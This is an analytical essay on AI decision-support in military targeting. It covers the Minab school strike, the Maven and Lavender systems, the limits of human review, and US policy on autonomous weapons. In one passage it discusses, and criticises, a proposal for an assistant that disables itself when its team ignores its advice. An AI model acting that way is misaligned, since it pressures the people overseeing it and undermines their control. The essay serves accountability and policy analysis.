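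The best independent count comes from Airwars, which spent months matching names to the dead. It identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates the total at 157 to 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Researchers couldn't visit the site, and Iran's government controlled much of the information, but some early doubts about the toll have not held up. Boys and girls used separate parts of the school building, and the prosecutor's list, published in Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, includes 73 boys. A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) had said that reports of 65 dead boys made no sense at a girls' school.

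The table separates the better-supported facts from the open questions. Many of these facts depend on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation.

| Question | Best supported | Alleged or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who struck the school? | US forces, according to officials involved in the US investigation | The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
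| How old was the information? | It missed changes that satellite images showed by about 2016 or 2017 | When anyone last checked the entry |
| Was the school on a target list? | Yes, in a site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Whether staff thought this building was a factory or an arms depot |
| Who reviewed it? | No civilian-harm specialist did | Who approved the strike, and which images they saw |
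| Did AI nominate it? | Staff put the site into Maven, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day | Whether software or a person first proposed it, and whether Claude processed its file |

Reuters reported within days that US investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the strike on the school (Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). President Trump suggested Iran might have fired the missiles. Eight munitions experts who examined a video for the Washington Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and Iran has no Tomahawks. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said two Tomahawks had hit the school and its grounds.

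The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Washington Post and experts it consulted found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that separate entrances had been added by early 2016. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2026 the military was therefore using a description that had been wrong for about ten years.

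At least one American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Los Angeles Times. A US official went further, telling the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Either way, the information did not reach the staff who prepared the target.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets and assigns an agency to update each entry. A source told the Washington Post that either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for updating the Minab site's entry. According to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*, the New York Times reported that Centcom officers had worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence. If so, more accurate missiles or coordinates would not have helped, because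 the military was wrong about the building itself.

Albergotti's sources blame people for the strike, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg cite too much reliance on AI. These explanations can both be right. Albergotti's sources were mainly explaining how the mistake got onto the target list. They thought the compound was probably on a list the US had built up over decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post he would be surprised if it wasn't. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught the mistake later, saying some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.

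Maven may therefore have moved the site up the list without having proposed it. That would still be a serious contribution, because a low-ranked site might have waited for weeks, giving people more time to check it. But nobody has published the site's ranking or the reasons for it. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, concludes that Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault and that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

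### Why another review would not have caught it

Suppose a reviewer sees only a file that describes the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If nobody updated the file after the building changed, it looks exactly the same whether the building is still military or is now a school:

P(this file | school) = P(this file | military building) = 1

The file therefore gives neither a person nor a program any evidence about which of the two is true.

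Adding more reviewers doesn't help either if they all rely on the same information. According to US doctrine and the officials Bloomberg interviewed, a target traditionally passes through six groups of people, from analysts to launch crews. If each group independently missed one wrong target in five, all six would miss only about one wrong target in 15,600. But if all six relied on the same outdated description and had no other evidence, none of them would notice the school.

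Newer evidence was available. A current photograph might have shown the playground, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can search far more information than people can. That is plausible only if someone has told the program to compare old and new images or search the web.

Military experts told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two before a strike and sent anything odd for closer analysis by image-comparison software. But a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to find the site odd, and some staff expected Maven to warn them of outdated information. If both accounts apply to Minab, the reviewer was relying on a software warning, but the software would compare images only after the reviewer became suspicious.

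Staff who assumed the information was current because Maven raised no alert made an error of omission, the kind that the experiments with cadets and soldiers did not test. The lack of an alert is reassuring only if Maven would have raised one for a bad record, and the officials did not know why staff believed it would. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contracts promise.

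Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work. Such a check needs two conflicting sources. The program might flag a site like Minab if it could read the 2019 note or a recent image, but if it could read only the main database, it would find a consistent description of a military building.

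The UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment. The mission could reach this legal conclusion without settling what the software did, because the obligation to verify is the same whether the error began with an analyst or a program.

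### Cuts to civilian-harm work

Civilian-harm specialists might have been a more independent check because they map schools, clinics and other civilian activity around a target instead of only rereading its file. By the time of the war, the Pentagon had lost most of them. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports this work across the armed forces, had shrunk from 40 staff to seven civilians and two service members.

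The DoD Inspector General (2026) had begun to evaluate this work before the cuts and published the findings on 14 May. The findings cover a 2022 plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was supposed to complete by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision on their proposals by April 2026, but parts of the department had already ended funding for a civilian-harm database, stopped holding steering committee meetings and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

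None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline. The cuts were one cause, and the DoD Inspector General also found slow hiring and poor guidance from the steering committee. The Inspector General warns in the report that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security writes that the report reveals a violation of both the policy and the law. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance, saying that reviews were under way.

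These findings show that the checks had weakened before the war, but not that the cuts caused the Minab strike. The officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders did not involve the team in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether a specialist would have raised questions about the school.

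The no-strike list, which should contain schools, was also out of date before the cuts, so a larger staff using it could still have missed the school. Wes Bryant, who joined the Civilian Protection Center in 2024, told the Associated Press that it was well known at the Pentagon that the list was outdated, and that Hegseth's staff cuts stopped the centre's work on updating it.

They also made it harder to learn from later mistakes. The day after the inspector general's report came out, The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander of the Iran campaign had dismissed accounts of civilian casualties and said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The database that lost its funding could have helped corroborate those reports.

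### Which records would settle the disputes

Outsiders can't tell which past strikes involved AI. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. If units did not record the software's role in each strike, even officials with full access might be unable to reconstruct it.

Such information can stay hidden for years. Maven's part in a 2019 attack in Syria became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. During the American raid in Barisha on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm workers driving home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

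If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. People then inferred that the vehicle was hostile, and the result was a wrong target. An accuracy test that counted detected vehicles would have scored this case as a success.

Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where reported harm rose after its introduction. That is a reason to doubt general claims that AI makes strikes safer. But more strikes or looser rules can also increase civilian deaths, so comparing the years before and after Maven's introduction can't isolate its effect. Casualty counts are more useful for establishing who died and disproving claims that nobody did.

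Leaks can reveal practices that don't appear in official rules, such as the 20-second approvals in Gaza, but leakers may want to shift blame onto software, a rival office or a political opponent. Officials who issue denials may have the same motive, and their denials can also be narrowly true. Hegseth's statement would be accurate even if Maven had chosen every target and a person had approved each one without reading the file. The Israeli statement that directives require independent examination would be accurate even if commanders had ignored them.

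For Minab, the most useful records would be the target entry's history, with the date and author of each change, and Maven's log for the site. The history would show whether a person or a program first proposed the site and who failed to update the entry. The log would show whether Maven raised or lowered the site's priority and whether it gave any warning. Investigators would also need to know which images and documents each reviewer opened, how long they spent on them, and what any language model wrote about the site. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether staff had used Maven to identify the school and whether a person had verified the target.

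For Gaza, the equivalent records are the dates on which commanders changed Lavender's cut-off, the results of the original accuracy check, and a log of approvals and rejections. Records of the time spent on each name would test the 20-second claim directly. To find out how many wrong targets reviewers caught, someone would also have to investigate a random sample of approved and rejected names, using evidence Lavender did not have.

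The Minab investigation may already contain much of this. Officials said it had been all but complete for months, but top Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. A provision in the House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the investigation to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee, but in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

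## When a person should make the decision

Reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, and the staff who prepared the Minab strike worked from a description about ten years out of date. Even if a person approved every strike, it is hard to see what the approval achieved. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) lists three things that human control should provide: someone to catch the machine's failures, someone to hold accountable, and someone who acts as a moral agent. A reviewer could provide one of these without the others.

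### The case for human judgement

A person might recognise a situation that a model's training data didn't include. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, doubts that this helps at the last minute. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one, and they have to judge it by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers could in principle build them into a model. He also asks why one person under stress would do better in a situation too novel for a model trained on extensive data.

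His argument holds when the reviewer knows no more than the software. But a soldier who has watched the same van deliver bread every morning has a systematic reason to hold fire that isn't in any database. Petrov had a similar advantage because he had an idea of how an American attack would begin, which the satellites couldn't measure. A person can be a useful last check if they have separate knowledge, but probably not if they just look at the same image as the software for ten seconds.

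Human correction can make things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. However, catapult launches are all much alike, and engineers know exactly what a good one looks like. Telling a bomber from an aid worker varies much more from case to case, and engineers have no such exact standard for it. People also get it wrong without using software, as they did in Kabul.

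Another argument is that some targeting decisions require a value judgement. Software can estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but proportionality also requires someone to decide whether that number is excessive. A lawful strike can still be a bad idea, according to the commentary in War on the Rocks. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether forces should carry it out.

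Its hypothetical case concerns an enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths, who is staying in a compound near an important cultural site. Staff have identified him with certainty, and the expected civilian harm is within the legal limit. But he is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, which a strike would almost certainly end, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. A general rule is unlikely to cover this case, though it might settle many ordinary ones, so a person who knows about the talks should make the decision.

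People also want somebody to answer for a wrong strike, but a person who approves it in name only may just absorb the blame. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* warns that calling the strike a "human error" could hide the wider targeting process's role. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Holding only the last person responsible could therefore make that person less willing to catch mistakes.

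Santoro would spread responsibility more widely. Military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy and deploy the software. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more culpable than one who followed proper procedures. This is a good answer to the claim that only a final approver can be accountable, but without records of who decided what, the people responsible can blame each other. Commanders who set the pace should also be held responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that deliberately shortening the time for verification doesn't excuse a failure to take the precautions the law requires.

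The dignity argument doesn't depend on accuracy. Heyns (2017) describes killing by autonomous weapons as "death by algorithm". *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) sets out two common versions of the objection. One is that a machine can't understand the value of a life and so treats its victim as an object. The other is that only human reasoning can justify a decision to kill.

Critics reply that dignity is vague and that many undignified things are legal (Defense One, 2015). Heller (2023) challenges all objections that rest on the weapon not being human. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that people program and deploy autonomous weapons, and that it isn't obvious how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who fires at coordinates from a distant headquarters. Artillery crews have killed people they couldn't see for more than a century. If dignity requires somebody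 to consider each victim as an individual, much of ordinary warfare fails the test. Those who still accept the dignity argument should object to a machine's decision even if it would kill fewer civilians, so no experiment can settle the matter.

Finally, people can show mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which a half-dressed enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench. Orwell, who admitted he was a poor shot, could lawfully have fired but didn't, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. But soldiers feel anger as well as pity, and Heller, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, insists that any comparison with machines must also count the soldiers who intentionally kill civilians.

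Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this reply by basing their argument on choice instead of compassion. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but doesn't oblige them to, and a person can decline for any reason or none. They argue that an autonomous weapon would use force to the full extent the law allows. But a soldier who is free to choose can also choose to be cruel.

A person who is free to refuse also needs information that could give them a reason to. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score has nothing that might prompt mercy, as the sight of the man's trousers did for Orwell. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a pilot who could see the scene. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was escorting an American convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb them, but he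 saw that the fire wasn't destroying vehicles, worried about the people nearby, and held off. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

### When waiting costs lives

Cantwell had time to wait, but delay sometimes kills people. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the four-star general in charge of Centcom then had to approve every bomb dropped in the country. He says the United States missed a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of the restrictions. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

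Those delays came from strict rules and the need for very senior approval, so they are weak evidence against a ten-minute review by a competent officer. Long delays can also cause mistakes, because a family might move into a building during the 45 days.

Jamming makes it harder to keep a person in control of an attack. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) describes how Ukraine responded to Russian jamming with drones that can operate without human supervision. A drone that needs approval in its last seconds of flight can't attack if the enemy has cut the radio link. A person can still choose the target, or the area and type of target, before launch, but can't call off the attack if a bus arrives while the drone is on its way.

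Feldman and colleagues want trained operators to watch how such weapons behave instead of approving every attack, much as handlers once managed war elephants. But jamming can cut off those operators too. Feldman and colleagues also warn that a swarm of drones that loses communication might attack the wrong targets. So someone has to decide before launch what a drone should do when it loses contact.

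Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking the output of nuclear warning software could use up the minutes the software saves. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes and analysts need six to assess the warning, leaving 24 for the decision. With software that does the assessment in one minute, 22 minutes would remain if staff needed seven to verify it, and 27 if they needed two. The time saved depends on how quickly people can check the answer, and checking is difficult when nobody can follow how the software reached it.

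### Moving judgement into design

Santoro concludes that a late override is the least trustworthy safeguard in combat. He thinks people should make the most important judgements earlier, when they design the system and write the rules of engagement. Above all, they must decide how many missed targets to accept in order to avoid wrong ones.

A simple calculation shows what this involves. Let p be the probability that an object is a valid target, and suppose that striking a wrong target is w times as bad as missing a valid one. Striking is the better choice when p > (1 − p)·w, which is the same as

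p > w / (1 + w)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as failing to strike a valid target, forces should strike only when the probability that the target is valid is above 90 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent. Choosing this ratio is a moral and political decision, and there is a good case for senior people making it once and answering for it, instead of leaving each tired officer to pick a different value.

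The history of accidents partly supports Santoro. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and no crew could have fixed them in the minute before firing on the Tornado. But a threshold works only if p is accurate, and at Minab any probability based on the old file would have been far too high. The formula also assumes that hitting a valid target is always good. Staff are sure who the commander in ceasefire talks is, but killing him would do harm.

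Santoro still wants people involved during operations, but as monitors who look for signs that the whole system is going wrong. That job is also difficult. Suppose a system's share of wrong strikes doubles from 4 to 8 per cent. In 50 strikes, the expected number of wrong ones rises from two to four. But even at the old rate, about one in seven sets of 50 strikes would include four or more wrong ones. Monitors would need data from many more strikes to be confident that the rate had changed, and they would have to find out which strikes were wrong.

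Human judgement early in the targeting process can complement judgement later on. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) considers the duty to verify targets separately at three stages: deciding what legally counts as a target, classifying a person or object, and identifying or locating it. A reviewer at the end can't repair a definition of "fighter" that includes police officers. But later review can catch facts that people writing even a good definition couldn't know, such as that a school has opened in a former barracks.

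### What a reviewer needs

If a person is to catch errors just before a strike, several conditions probably have to hold. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough time | A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of following wrong advice in a civilian experiment | Supported, but not tested on targeting staff |
| A source the machine did not use | Calculations of shared error, and the contrast between Petrov and Minab | Supported by theory and cases |
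| A first judgement before seeing the machine's | Doctors and cadets who answered first often kept their answers, including some wrong ones | Partly supported, with a cost in missed targets |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Accounts of pressure on reviewers in Gaza | Proposed |
| Sight of rejected options | People often chose wrongly even when the right answer was on the list | Proposed, and probably not enough alone |
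| A manageable caseload | Research on workload and attention in other jobs | Indirectly supported |

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each needs ten minutes of review, the daily reviews take about 167 hours, which requires 14 people working 12-hour shifts without a break. Stadelmann and colleagues suggest checking selectively and giving priority to anomalies, cases near the limits of what the software can handle, and irreversible decisions. That could save time on intermediate steps, but every lethal strike would still need checking because it is irreversible.

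More time helps little unless the reviewer has something new to look at. According to an article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, Israeli commanders must consider the sensor data, the dates of images and the intercepted communications behind a proposed target. Checking the dates is quick and useful, because a reviewer who sees that an image is old can look for a newer one. The officers who described 20-second approvals in Gaza can't have had time to follow this procedure for each name.

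In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, to protect the reviewer's first judgement. The reviewer would still see the recommendation. That may not be enough, because Shi and colleagues also hid the model's confidence, and its wrong answers still misled people. Hiding the recommendation as well should protect the reviewer better, but it would not solve a problem that Amoroso and colleagues identify in Gaza-style systems, where the reviewer starts from a list of names that is itself the recommendation.

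Freedom to refuse without fear may be the easiest condition to overlook. An Israeli source cited by Amoroso and colleagues said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. By that measure, a reviewer who stops a wrong strike looks less productive than one who approves it. The interface's design can also discourage refusal. Talbert notes that approval becomes the default if approving takes one click and challenging takes five.

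Talbert also wants one person to find a target and another to authorise the strike, with the second person explaining in one sentence why the target qualifies at that moment. No published study has tested either measure with targeting staff. The *Vincennes* showed that a second person adds little when they rely on the first one's report, and Talbert admits that a written reason can become a ritual. The second person could also copy the reason from the software's summary.

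### Options that never reach the commander

These conditions all concern targets that the reviewer can see. Talbert calls it a "triage trap" when software removes the alternatives before a commander sees them. The commander then sees one target and can only approve or reject it, whereas automation bias distorts a choice among visible targets. The missing alternative might be a better target, an innocent explanation or a reason to wait.

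Talbert saw something similar while playing on the enemy side in a training exercise. Software was monitoring a hotel's cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, so the software ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk, but only because another sensor had picked up signs that he had left.

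Human staffs have always filtered options too, and a commander can't decide anything if shown every possibility. But a commander can ask an analyst what else they considered, while software may keep no usable record of the options it filtered out. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

Staff could also check a random sample of what the software left out. Suppose the software examines 1,000 sites, puts 20 on the commander's list and leaves two rocket launchers among the other 980. If analysts check a tenth of those 980 sites, they have about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one launcher. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a particular missed target, but over many weeks it would show how often the software misses targets. Nobody appears to have published such figures for a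 targeting system.

### Software that checks people

Usually software proposes and a person checks. It may work better for the person to propose and the software to check, because a tired planner can forget to consult a list that a program would consult every time. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* argues that discussion has focused on keeping AI from attacking civilians and neglected the duty to take active precautions to protect them.

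Palantir has demonstrated one such tool, the Collateral Concern Check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places near a proposed target. It always searches the no-strike list, and users choose the search distance, the number of checks and any other data to include. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups. A related program marks possible civilians in the area, and staff confirm or reject each marking.

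Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues for software that recognises protected emblems, and cites the Israeli strike on a visibly marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy in 2024. Fighters could misuse an emblem, but a warning from the software would only require a person to look again. Völkerrechtsblog argues that a check against open sources was feasible at Minab too.

Suppose people approve 100 strikes and ten are on wrong targets. A program flags seven of those and, mistakenly, nine of the 90 valid targets. Staff now have 16 cases to re-examine instead of 100, and a false alarm takes some of their time but kills nobody, unless the target is about to attack. The three wrong targets that weren't flagged are the danger, because staff may treat the lack of a warning as clearance, as some at Centcom reportedly did with Maven.

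Palantir's tool is a product demonstration, and the company has published no error rates for it. Deptula thinks such checks suit counter-insurgency but not a war with China, where forces might face tens of thousands of targets a day. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that such a war would put civilians at greater risk, partly because jamming could send weapons off course. The official added that even small improvements would be worth making.

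The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes an AI "red team" that would continuously challenge targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. If the red team and the targeting software use similar language models, the evidence on correlated errors suggests that the red team would miss many of the software's mistakes.

### Training people and software together

Stadelmann and colleagues propose co-learning, in which people and software learn from each other over a long period. Operators would give feedback to a model that keeps learning, and the model would show them the basis for its recommendations. Much of this would happen in "co-learning labs", where teams act out operations while helmet cameras, radios and tracking systems record them.

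One example is a sergeant who must identify an isolated member of her own forces during a rescue, under fire and perhaps in an ambush. The software has data from earlier exercises on what she tends to notice, so it highlights what she is likely to miss. She has learned when its advice is reliable.

This is the most direct attempt to make the software complement a particular team, because it would adapt the software to that team's mistakes. But if engineers trained the software on the sergeant's decisions, it would copy her mistakes, and the two would be wrong about the same cases more often. They would need to train it on the correct answers, with extra weight on the cases she got wrong. Engineers can get those answers from an exercise, but often can't get them from combat.

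Stadelmann and colleagues call the military version speculative. It needs models that keep learning after they go into use. Most models don't, and those that do can lose what they learned earlier. Training might also make operators overconfident. A separate version for every team would be harder to test than one standard product, and would lose some of its value whenever someone on the team changed posts.

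The paper imagines that an assistant might disable itself if its team ignored it too often, so that the team would be more likely to follow its advice on ethics. This seems likely to backfire because it would penalise people for disagreeing with the software, even when they were right. Joint exercises with honest feedback about who was wrong would be simpler to start with, and armed forces could test them with the models they already have.

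### More strikes within the law

Shereshevsky argues, in work with Yuval Shany, that faster target production can erode restraint even if each strike is lawful. A reviewer would not prevent this even by catching every wrong target. Armies have usually stayed well below what the law of war allows, partly because they couldn't find enough targets, and software could remove that limit.

A staff that once found 100 targets a year would find 18,250 at the rate in the essay's example, 50 a day. If each strike killed one civilian on average and every strike was proportionate, civilian deaths would rise from 100 to 18,250 a year without a single unlawful strike. Proportionality offers little protection against this increase because commanders assess each attack separately.

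Shereshevsky says this is a theoretical argument, not an empirical finding. An army also needs aircraft and bombs, and may not strike many of the targets on its list. The theory does fit a Washington Post investigation, which, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that Israel used AI to keep up the pace of its strikes in Gaza after it had exhausted a list of targets compiled over years. But a country determined to cause great destruction might have done so without AI, a question Shereshevsky leaves open.

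Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that involve decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed numerical limit, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. It could also encourage armies to select targets without software, even where software would make fewer mistakes.

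A commander could restore some of the old limit without new law by capping strikes at the number the staff can properly review. With 14 reviewers and ten minutes for each target, that would still allow about 1,000 strikes a day, so the cap would do more to protect the quality of review than to restrain the war. Someone who reviews targets one at a time cannot judge whether 1,000 lawful strikes are too many, because that depends on the whole campaign.

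## What governments and AI companies require

Commanders could introduce many of these safeguards themselves, but few written rules require them to. Rules for military AI apply mostly to autonomous weapons and much less to decision-support systems, which armed forces reportedly used in Gaza and Iran.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

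This requirement applies to a weapon's design and doesn't oblige anyone to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, an officer might send a drone to hunt for radar stations in one valley for two hours. That decision could satisfy the directive even if nobody sees the particular radar the drone attacks.

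The primer also quotes a US government paper from 2018 that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. Some flexibility makes sense, since a crew facing a missile has seconds and people planning a strike on a building may have days. But the directive sets no minimum time for review and doesn't list the evidence an operator must see, so it would be hard to prove that a commander had allowed too little judgement.

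The rules require developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and make clear how to switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that they have taught operators what the system can and can't do.

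These rules would help an operator understand the weapon, but would help less in judging the target. An interface could meet them without showing that a satellite image is ten years old. The directive's policy rules also don't require anyone to measure how many wrong targets operators catch. Suppose two crews each review 100 proposed targets, ten of them wrong. One crew rejects eight of the wrong ones and the other approves all 100. If both crews understood the controls, the interface would meet the rules in both cases.

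The U.S. Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. The second exemption seems to cover air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis. A weapon that targets only objects can still kill the people inside them, as when Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 2003 after its software misidentified them as missiles.

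The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver and report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. But DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss publicly which weapons had been reviewed.

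Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. It covers autonomous weapons, which by definition need no person in the loop, yet a defence official claims in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, but that is a much weaker safeguard than having a person approve each attack.

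### The gap for software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it appears not to cover the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that fires nothing. At Minab, the Tomahawk missiles could have met every requirement in the directive and still destroyed the school, because the mistake was in the information that staff used to choose the target.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because software that combines sensor data and selects targets now does much of what people used to fear the weapon itself would do. One objection is that it would be hard to decide which programs count. In Airwars' fictional case, a translation program and a phone register both helped to put Christo on the list, and few people would call either a weapon. Reviewing every update to every such program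 could also delay fixes for known faults.

The change might also achieve less than it seems likely to. If a person still approved each target, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and so be exempt from the senior review. The rules on testing, training and interfaces would apply, which would be an improvement, because someone would have to test Maven against an enemy who uses decoys. But those rules would still not require anyone to count the mistakes that reviewers catch.

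In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues more modestly that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress might close part of the gap. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase to planning software, though the bill doesn't explain what such judgement involves either. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, which is useful, but the reports could include only mistakes that somebody had noticed.

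### The revision and the push for speed

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", but the memorandum neither requires a person to approve strikes nor withdraws the existing wording on human judgement. No revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

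A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn about the dangers of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or gave commanders less room for judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

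The Pentagon had prioritized speed since January, when Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and orders faster purchasing of the newest models.

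In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a project that is supposed to prepare it by October 2027 and to develop a purchasing process built around rapid testing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders set nearer deadlines two months after the announcement.

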